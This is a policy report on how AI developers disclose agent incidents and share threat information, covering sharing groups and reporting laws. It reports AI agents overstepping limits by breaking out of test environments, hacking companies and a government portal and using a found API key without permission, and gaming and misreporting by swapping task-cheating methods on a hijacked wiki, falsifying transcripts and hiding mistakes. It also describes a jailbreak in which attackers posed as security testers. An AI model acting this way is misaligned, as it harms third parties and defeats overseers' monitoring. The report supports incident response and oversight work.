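Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* attributes OpenAI's breakout to the same contractor's mistake. That doesn't fit the Hugging Face intrusion, where the agents escaped through a flaw in Artifactory. The Medicare agent was doing research on the internet, so it had no sealed environment to escape from. ComplexDiscovery, which covers legal technology, also counts the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies with incidents that summer, and argues that the cases involved different failures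 of containment, configuration, authorisation and test integrity. Fixing Irregular's environments would have prevented only some of these incidents.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the fix worked. A critic quoted by The Record, a security news site, complained that Irregular's statement gave no dates and no criteria for verifying the improvements, and said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests safely but has not said when it will come out.

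### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders at Hugging Face, and says that disclosure prompted the review. It told the contractor, Irregular, on 27 July. Irregular says in Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* that it told the other developers before the end of the month. Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection before the review, so Irregular seems to have passed on the warning within about four days.

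A public warning led one developer to search, and that search led to private warnings for at least two more. The private warnings worked well because all three developers used the same contractor, which knew whom to call. A developer with a different contractor would have had to rely on the public posts. In its post, Anthropic encouraged other companies to run similar reviews.

These dates support the claim that public warnings prompt checks, but also show that the content of the warning matters. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's statement, not after Hugging Face's notice five days earlier. Other developers could recognise their own situation in OpenAI's statement, but a notice about an unidentified attacker gave them little reason to search their test logs.

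It is harder to show that an earlier warning would have led to earlier checks. If OpenAI had recognised its agents at RubyGems in May and said so, Anthropic might have searched its transcripts about ten weeks sooner, before some of the year's break-ins. OpenAI might also have caught the problem before its agent reached the Medicare portal. But a flood of junk packages on a registry for Ruby programmers might not have made anyone stop their tests, because it was less dramatic than the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company well known to AI developers.

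### Two cases that researchers traced to OpenAI

On 12 May, a day after the flood of packages began, Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team announced that the registry was dealing with a "major malicious attack". Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that RubyGems closed new registrations for four days. The packages mostly collected public documents from British government websites, which made little sense as a criminal goal.

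Nobody outside OpenAI knew who was responsible until 11 September, when Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, published its analysis. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or author field. OpenAI agents that had taken over a little-used German wiki had also opened 49 of the same files by the same methods. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks". The agents also tried to steal users' API keys (credentials that programs use to log in) through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until July.

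Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face intrusion, or it had found the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems. The first is more plausible than it might seem, because OpenAI's cost figures show it was still paying for a huge search in October. But the attack should have been one of the easier cases to find, since the packages carried OpenAI's initials and the attack had been public since May.

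OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki, using it as a message board to share ways of cheating on their tasks. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about this and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

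That is a reasonable description of the damage to a dormant wiki, but the researchers used the wiki to identify the RubyGems attackers. The two incidents happened at about the same time. If OpenAI had published the pattern as soon as it understood it, RubyGems might have learned much sooner who was attacking it. A developer that judges each incident only by its own harm can easily miss such connections.

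### The issuer's reasons for waiting

A developer whose agent breaks into a system has to announce its own failure, and opponents may use the announcement against it in court. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach violated Australian law. The developer also controls most of the evidence, so it can nearly always say truthfully that its investigation isn't finished.

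Kwon gave the Australian inquiry two explanations. The first was that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. This might justify a delay of a few days, but not 29. Anthropic contacted its victims three days after finding the incidents, while it was still investigating. Services Australia also had server logs that OpenAI lacked, so an earlier email would probably have helped OpenAI establish the facts. OpenAI took a month to prepare its report, and the agency still had to validate it.

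The second explanation, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, was that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This helps explain why the email went to an inbox for security tips and not to a minister, but not why OpenAI sent it in September. Kwon called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI should have informed the affected parties much sooner.

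Google said that the break-ins had caused no harm and didn't need public disclosure. It did not regard them as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), because Gemini had stopped once it identified the systems as real. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find weaknesses and report them to the owner. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to test its systems, and these three companies had not invited Google.

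Google's silence probably harmed defenders less than OpenAI's did, because the techniques were ordinary and Google informed the three companies and the authorities, although it hasn't said when. The silence mainly hurt other people's understanding of the problem, since legislators and security teams discussed agent breakouts for seven weeks without knowing that a fourth large American developer had had one. They still have only Google's word that there was no harm, because it has not named the companies.

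Anthropic is an exception. It published details of its own models' break-ins in six days, but had taken about two months to tell the public about the GTG-1002 attackers. If embarrassment were the main cause of delay, Anthropic would probably have taken longer to disclose its own models' break-ins. Timing may explain the difference. OpenAI had just disclosed something worse, and Anthropic's post lists several ways its own incidents were less serious. Anthropic also had to expect that Irregular's other clients would soon find the same fault. A developer that discovers a breach when nobody else is discussing breaches has less to gain by disclosing first.

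Anthropic's case is the only one in the table in which the developer gave the public the first account. Journalists forced disclosure at Meta and Google, researchers forced it for RubyGems, and a prime minister announced the Medicare breach. This is fairly strong evidence that developers hold back from disclosing breaches, and it probably understates the problem, because the table can't include breaches that nobody has disclosed.

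### Promises to notify sooner

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misalignment and published six new incident reports. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could collect several cases in one report. Any employee can now flag an incident and request publication, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI plans to publish some cases before it has finished investigating or fixing them.

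*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the framework as a process for reporting safety issues internally. The framework's public deadlines appear in an Australian official's email of 18 September, which cites news reports. OpenAI aims to publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Counted from 12 August, these targets would have made the Medicare breach public by 20 or 28 August, before OpenAI told the agency.

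The targets give OpenAI wide discretion. It decides when an incident is ready, and neither target covers incidents that need a major investigation, which are likely the ones outsiders most need to hear about. The Medicare breach was not among the six incidents OpenAI published on 16 September, although the portal was already offline. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who welcomed the process but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary".

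The six reports also vary in how useful they are to people outside OpenAI. Several, about models that hid mistakes from users or wrote themselves new instructions, matter mainly to researchers. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes another case, in which a model answering a question about earnings in a Californian county found an exposed API key and used it without permission. The key's owner needed a private notice telling them to replace it, however long OpenAI took to publish the report.

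At the October hearing, Kwon more usefully promised that OpenAI will now tell affected parties straight away, even if it doesn't fully understand what happened, and will keep them updated. The company has also begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. Kwon said this had allowed it to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, compared with the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email. This is only one example, and the company chose it, but it suggests that better monitoring can shorten both delays.

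Anthropic and Meta have made vaguer commitments. Anthropic promised to monitor its tests more continuously and arrange an outside review by METR, but its July post sets no deadline for notifying victims. The company told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of the country's government websites.

OpenAI's promise to notify immediately applies to the organisations its agents have affected. By 6 October, it had told more than 100 of them worldwide about such incidents, but the public knew about only a few.

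## Sharing with selected partners

OpenAI's private notices went to organisations that its agents had already affected. AI developers and the US government have also set up standing arrangements for sharing information with chosen partners, often before anyone has suffered harm. The Frontier Model Forum runs a confidential exchange among its member companies. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early access to a model that finds software flaws. Gold Eagle, which the White House announced on 14 July 2026, is a clearinghouse where companies and federal agencies coordinate the repair of such flaws. The AI-ISAC, a planned information sharing and analysis center for AI threats, still existed only as a draft memo in February 2026.

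Glasswing and Gold Eagle deal mainly with vulnerabilities rather than attacks in progress, but they are still relevant to alerts. Glasswing has the most explicit rule on when partners' knowledge becomes public, and the White House wants Gold Eagle to give defenders threat information as well as fixes.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Project Glasswing | Gold Eagle | AI-ISAC (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
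| Members | Six large AI developers | About 50 organisations at first, then about 150 more | Federal agencies and mostly unnamed companies | Undecided |
| What they share | Flaws in AI models, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Access to the model and the flaws it finds | Software flaws and fixes | Threats to and from AI |
| How fast | No stated deadline | Publication after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch | No stated deadline | Undecided |
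| What recipients may pass on | Uses limited to nine safety and security purposes | Since May 2026, findings may go to anyone | No stated rule | Undecided |
| What outsiders receive | Better-protected models and some guidance | Patches, advisories and statistics | Flaws and suggested fixes on a public website | Possibly government alerts |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what the agreement covers. It allows members to share vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards. They can also share threats, meaning attempts to get into an AI model or manipulate it, along with the likely attackers and indicators. The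 agreement also covers what the forum calls capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon.

The forum defines threats as those to AI models, which covers only part of an agent attack. The GTG-1002 operators manipulated Claude by posing as security testers, so Anthropic could have told the other members about the trick and the accounts involved. But most of the harm in that campaign fell on banks, manufacturers and government agencies, which is outside the forum's definition.

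The agreement also allows members only nine uses of the information they receive, such as improving their own detection systems, testing their models and planning for incidents. Warning a possible victim is not listed. A member that learned through the forum that an attacker was interested in hospitals might have to check with the source before telling a hospital.

The forum reports in a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It says the exchange has made members' models safer but gives no figures or examples, so outsiders can't tell whether a warning sent this way has ever stopped an attacker. The forum's page on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three publications since March 2025, all about the exchange itself.

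The forum's members may find the channel most useful for protecting their own products. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that relays a Bloomberg report, states that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. The forum plans to try sharing information with other AI companies and is exploring how to share it with governments.

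### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026 with partners that included Apple, Microsoft, Google and the security company CrowdStrike. The partners received Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release because it believed no company had strong enough safeguards against serious misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software.

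Glasswing normally has little to do with attacks in progress, but at one partner bank the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account.

Anthropic follows the software industry's usual timetable. It publishes a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first, which gives users time to update. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, Anthropic's agreements with partners originally included confidentiality terms that the partners had requested. In May Anthropic relaxed these terms, so partners can now share findings with other companies, authorities, the press and the public.

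Selective disclosure works better for flaws than for attacks. If Microsoft receives a private warning about a flaw and fixes it, every customer who installs the update benefits, including those outside Glasswing. But a private warning about an agent with stolen passwords protects few people beyond those who receive it.

Even for software flaws, protection arrives slowly. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and found 23,019 possible flaws by 22 May. It had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 projects, according to the company's count, which Coopersmith (2026) relayed to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Of the 530 most serious reports, 75 had led to a patch. Most of the delay came from checking and repairing each flaw. Some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

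In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger when the project was almost five months old. Only about a tenth of 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his counts against the ledger.

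In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier had already objected to the May figures because Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but it could correct totals that don't match without helping an attacker.

### Gold Eagle

President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. White House (2026) lists the agencies behind it as the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security through CISA, and the Department of War. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, participation is voluntary and companies have no duty to report anything.

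Gold reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House declined to name the companies in the clearinghouse. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes them as AI developers, including some that release open-source models, and providers of essential services. Their engineers work with the government's to check reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and fix them. One aim is to avoid having several organisations scan for the same flaw.

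Gold Eagle is more open to outsiders than Glasswing. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they wish, through VINCE, a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Reported flaws and suggested fixes later appear there publicly. A small foreign company could therefore use the results without belonging to the clearinghouse, but it cannot know how long it will have to wait for them.

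SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not announced, and may not have decided, which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but can't order a company to make them.

SC Media also expected Anthropic to take part, and reported that the company had committed to give federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence. If that includes reports on active campaigns, the government would hear about another campaign like GTG-1002 before the public does. This could speed up public warnings, since CISA already publishes them. It could also lead Anthropic to feel that it had done its duty once it had told the government.

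### The AI-ISAC and the centers that already exist

Of the four arrangements, the AI-ISAC is the closest to a warning service. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed it in July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, expects it to help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government. It says government agencies could then quickly alert businesses to dangers such as autonomous malware. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an economic sector.

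On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that he knew of no timeline for the center. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him as calling the plan a "pre-decisional memo" that contained several options. He wanted to avoid copying what private groups already do, and to get the center right so that the industry would not feel it needed a parallel group later. To some extent the industry already had such a group, since the Frontier Model Forum's exchange was almost a year old by then.

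The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology sector, thinks the government doesn't need a new center. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up separate centers for phishing or custom malware. Existing ISACs look at all the threats to their members together and can rank them. They already have trusted channels to the government and to each other, and each one knows how an attack would affect its own sector. The IT-ISAC also has forums for AI threats. The government can share any intelligence it has on such threats through these channels today.

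The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and attention. Its argument is still strong on distribution, because a hospital is more likely to act on a notice from a health ISAC it already knows than on one from a new body of AI companies.

Sector centers (ISACs) are weaker at collecting evidence. The first evidence of an agent attack may be in a developer's records of prompts and tool use, and a center may not have analysts who can interpret them. A center also can't easily combine evidence from several developers if few of them are members. The government could let a small body for AI developers collect and interpret the evidence while the existing ISACs deliver the warnings. The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose would work roughly this way.

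### The case for telling only partners

People are more candid when they know who will read what they write. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that it will lead to penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for competitors. A developer could never responsibly publish the exact prompts that defeated its safeguards, but it could give them to five other developers, who could test their own models against them the same day. A private notice may therefore be much more useful to other developers than any public alert.

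Private notices also protect victims. The records of an agent attack can contain a victim's passwords, a map of its network and its customers' personal data. Investigators need to see some of this, and a written agreement can limit what they do with it. Removing everything that could identify the victim takes time and may leave too little to investigate. If the police hope to make an arrest, publication can also show suspects which evidence to destroy.

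Secrecy can also help defenders surprise the attacker. A developer that bans an attacker's account on its own reveals the detection, and the attacker can move elsewhere with its software and stolen passwords intact. If the developer first contacts the other developers, the cloud company that hosts the attacker's server and the known victims, they can close the accounts, shut down the server and change the passwords within the same hour. This would fail if the attacker had read about the plan in advance. But the agent keeps working while the partners prepare, so this argument justifies only hours or a few days of silence, and only if they are actually preparing a response.

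Members who trust each other can also share raw records that they would not publish and ask each other what an odd pattern means. This helps them recognise an attack that someone has split between several companies' models.

Some evidence suggests that private warnings can spread widely. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into American telecommunications networks. In *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, Brown (2026) credits cooperation between companies, the FBI and other agencies with containing the attackers in the United States and getting information to 80 other countries whose networks were also targets. Irregular's warning to its other clients in July 2026 is a much smaller example.

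### The organisations outside

Partners tend to be large and easy for the issuer to reach. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had only six members, which did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. The LAMEHUG malware got its commands through Hugging Face from Qwen, a model developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. Both companies could have cut off the malware's access to the model, but neither belongs to the forum. If a forum member had discovered the attack, the forum's standing channel for sharing threats would not have reached them.

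Glasswing has expanded to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. But Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing* shows that no British company was among the original partners, although Britain is a close American ally with a large technology industry. Companies in poorer countries, or in countries the United States regards as rivals, are much less likely to be invited.

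Attackers can also avoid the effects of a warning by switching to a developer that didn't receive it. If Anthropic bans them and tells the other five members of the forum, they can move to a developer that isn't a member. No public case clearly shows attackers doing this because they knew who had been warned, and they may often change models for other reasons. The risk is still realistic, since the attackers in the Mexican intrusion were already using models from two companies. If attackers switch to a model they run themselves, only the possible targets can act, and most of those targets are outside every sharing group.

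Selective disclosure can also weaken the pressure for a public notice. The companies with the most influence over an issuer often already have the information, so they have little reason to complain about a delay. Companies left out, such as small manufacturers, can't complain about a warning they don't know exists. This effect is hard to measure, but it makes an informal promise to "publish later" less dependable than a fixed publication date.

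Adding partners reduces these problems, but each new recipient is another organisation that could leak the information, and members may share less with two hundred organisations than with five. A sharing group large enough to include every likely target would have little secrecy left. An issuer will therefore usually need some kind of public notice when an attack crosses sectors and countries, however good its private channels are.

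### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

In the United States, companies rely on a federal law when they share threat data. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the same initials as the agency CISA but is a separate thing. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the act covers the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". It protects companies in several ways:

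- Competitors can exchange this information without breaking antitrust law.
- Companies are not liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes or for disclosing personal information related to a threat.
- They keep legal privilege and trade secret protection for what they share.
- Nobody can obtain the shared information through freedom of information laws.
- Federal agencies can use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

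Brown adds that the act overrides conflicting state laws. It doesn't require anyone to share and sets no deadline for telling the public. Its protections mainly cover sharing between organisations and with the government, so a cautious company lawyer could easily conclude that a private notice is safer than a public alert.

The act's future is uncertain. It originally ran until 30 September 2025, then lapsed during a government shutdown. Congress restored it in November until 30 January 2026. After another brief lapse, President Trump signed a law on 3 February that extended it until 30 September. Congress attached the most recent renewal to a stopgap funding bill in September, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The act is now due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year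 Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

In early November Congress had not agreed on a longer renewal. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations had written to congressional leaders in support of it. But the Senate had not begun to debate its own version, after a vote to start debate failed in July over disputes about Iran and military spending. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has also held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

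Several industry associations told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the act, and said that the administration agreed. However, Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the 2025 lapse seemed to have had only a limited effect on sharing. That lapse lasted about six weeks, and companies had good reason to expect a renewal. The effect might be larger if Congress let the act expire for good, especially at companies whose lawyers had to approve a new arrangement from scratch.

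For agent threats, the House bill's content may matter as much as its date, because it would add a definition of AI to the act and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time. A jailbreak prompt or a long record of an agent's reasoning is less clearly a threat indicator than an internet address is. A developer that isn't sure whether the act covers such material may leave it out of what it shares, even though other developers would find it the most useful part.

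### ANCHOR-CI

In the summer of 2026, CISA created a set of councils called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It builds on CIPAC, a framework from 2006 that had no explicit focus on cybersecurity. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes four types of council: for individual sectors, for problems that cross sectors, for industries that don't fit the traditional sectors, and for regions. The councils share information and advise the Department of Homeland Security. Their initial term is two years, which the department's secretary can extend.

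The councils give companies and officials a place to meet, but they don't fill the gap that the 2015 act would leave. The act addresses the risk that companies could face lawsuits or antitrust cases over the information they share. Edwards mentions no protection against that risk, and a government department generally can't grant it without Congress.

Advisory councils could help with membership. A council for unusual industries might suit AI developers, which don't fit neatly into a traditional sector. Regional councils could reach a local water utility that has never joined an ISAC. But a council that meets to discuss risks is too slow to warn anyone of an agent attack that lasts four days. It would be more useful for agreeing in advance who should send a warning and who should receive it.

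### Partners first, the public after a fixed interval

An issuer can keep most of the benefits of private sharing if it sets a date for making the information public. Glasswing's 90-day rule is the clearest existing model. Partners get time to act, and everyone else knows roughly how long the secrecy can last.

Ninety days is far too long to keep an attack in progress secret. That limit would have let Anthropic withhold GTG-1002 until mid-December 2025, a month later than it published. The limit should depend on how long partners need to stop the attacker. Hugging Face and CERT-UA both published within a week of detection, and so did Anthropic when its own models were responsible. A limit of about seven days therefore seems achievable, with known victims told immediately and partners told the same day.

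Glasswing's backlog also shows that a deadline can be postponed indefinitely if the countdown doesn't start until someone has checked the evidence and written a report. Anthropic could hardly have published thousands of unchecked findings, many of which might be wrong. For an attack, though, the countdown should start when a person at the issuer first concludes that the activity is probably harmful.

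Some alerts will need a longer delay, for instance when police are about to seize the attacker's servers. An issuer could allow a short extension if an authority requests it in writing, and disclose the request afterwards. The authority would then have to give a reason for the delay, which outsiders never received in the case of GTG-1002.

The issuer can state in the notice when it becomes public, for example by marking it TLP:AMBER for seven days and giving the date when the label changes to TLP:CLEAR. Recipients would not have to ask for permission to share it after that date, and the information would become public even if the issuer was busy with something else. The issuer could also let recipients warn anyone they believe is in immediate danger before then. Anthropic's looser terms for Glasswing partners go further and let partners tell anyone.

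### A short public alert with restricted detail

The issuer can also publish a short alert immediately and give the sensitive details only to partners. This suits attacks that are still spreading, because possible targets don't have to wait for the interval to end. It also addresses the Frontier Model Forum's warning that tight deadlines lead to unreliable reports if they are set as though a full analysis were already complete. The issuer can write a short alert from what it already knows and state what is still unknown.

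The difficult part of writing the public version of an alert is deciding what to leave out. Anthropic's July post about its own models left out the name of the malicious package, which readers could have searched for. A public version should include at least one thing that an outside reader can search for, block or change.

Companies often publish a long account of the attack and share the technical indicators privately. For most defenders, it would be better to publish the attacker's addresses, the dates and the affected software, and to restrict the victims' names, working jailbreak prompts, details of unpatched flaws and detection methods. Publishing old addresses usually reveals little once the attacker has lost its accounts. An address that investigators are secretly watching is an exception, and the issuer could withhold it until they have finished.

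A short public alert can also help defenders get the restricted details. The issuer could list the ISACs and national CERTs that have them and give an address where other defenders can request them. A foreign hospital, for example, would then at least know that more information exists and whom to ask.

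## Laws that require reports to authorities

AI developers can choose whether to join a sharing group or publish an alert, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to an authority. None of these reporting rules requires the developer or the authority to warn other possible victims. Under the two American laws, developers usually don't have to report an agent's break-in unless it leads to something much worse.

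### The three rules side by side

The American entries in the table come from the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The RAISE Act got its final form on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable models on the EU market) to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) specifies the deadline in days.

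| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same definition | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Whether an agent's unauthorised access qualifies | Not by itself | Not by itself | Probably, if the breach is serious |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | 5 days for a serious breach; 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
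| Event that starts the clock | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | Developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Covered by the AI Act's confidentiality article |
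| Power or duty to warn the public | No duty and no express power; yearly anonymised report from 2027 | No duty and no express power; yearly anonymised report from 2028 | None in the Code |

The American developer must tell the appropriate authority for the incident, such as the police, within 24 hours, but only if there is a danger to life. This is the closest that either state comes to requiring an urgent warning.

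### What counts in California and New York

Both states define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. It can take four forms:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

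A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. No publicly reported agent incident in 2025 or 2026 came near these thresholds.

A cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Even a very damaging attack could therefore fall outside the definition if people directed it. The GTG-1002 operators picked the targets and approved the main steps, so Anthropic could have argued that their campaign didn't qualify.

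Both laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Qwen model that wrote LAMEHUG's commands was almost certainly trained with far fewer. California encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them.

The deception clause is the most likely to apply to an agent that has harmed nobody. The independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, which might count as subverting the developer's monitoring. The exception for tests may not cover falsified records, because the test was meant to elicit hacking. But somebody would still have to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and neither law includes a method for judging that. The developer makes this judgement first and has a conflict of interest, because the model is its own.

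A developer that wrongly decides not to report risks a fairly small fine. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face these penalties, although smaller developers of models covered by these laws also have to report.

### The five-day rule in the EU

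The Code is much better suited to agent threats. Its category of serious cybersecurity breaches explicitly includes cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies out its own weights. A developer's reasonable suspicion that its model led to the breach is enough to trigger a report.

The first report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer can mark details as not yet known. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and sends a final version with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reports that the Commission has published a form for these reports.

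This is close to the two-stage approach that would work for public alerts. California's form requires much less information than the EU report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. An official could start writing an alert from the EU report, but would have to question the developer first if they had only the Californian one.

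It isn't certain, however, that a break-in without further harm is a "serious incident" in the EU. Under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions take priority, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so a compromised system alone isn't enough. A developer could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of those harms. The more natural reading is that breaches count in their own right, since the drafters gave them a separate deadline and included the theft of weights, which may hurt nobody at first. The Code also doesn't explain how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

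Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* gives the general limit as 15 days, with a report due as soon as the provider has linked the system to the incident or found such a link reasonably likely. This duty probably matters little for agent threats now, because a general programming agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system and the EU has postponed the main requirements for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

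Few companies will send the AI Office reports under the Code. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the obligations for systemic risk.

Outsiders also cannot see what those companies report. If Anthropic had followed the five-day rule for GTG-1002, the AI Office would have learned of the campaign in September 2025, but the other possible targets would still have had to wait until November to hear about it.

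### One break-in under each rule

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an agent built on its largest model. The developer also operates its models in New York and has signed the EU Code. On 1 March 2027 (day 0), the agent enters a server belonging to a logistics company in Brazil and copies some files. The developer notices the intrusion on 20 April (day 50). Nobody is hurt and the damage is small.

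| Rule | Must the developer report? | Latest date for a report, if so | What other defenders hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | Day 65 (5 May) | Nothing at the time; perhaps a line in a yearly report |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | Day 53 (23 April) | Nothing at the time; perhaps a line in a yearly report |
| EU Code | Probably | Day 55 (25 April) | Nothing |

The yearly reports would be useless as warnings. If the break-in qualified, it could appear in the reports that both states are due to produce from January 2028, about ten months after it happened. These reports go to the governor and legislators and contain only anonymised information combined from several incidents. Defenders couldn't learn from them how the agent got in or what to look for.

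The Brazilian company might hear nothing either, because none of the three rules requires the developer to tell the server's owner. Data protection laws may require notices if the agent copied personal data, but those duties normally fall on the organisation that held the data, which doesn't know about the theft. SB 53 would give little protection to an employee of the developer who warned the Brazilian company, because its whistleblower rules cover disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to victims or the press.

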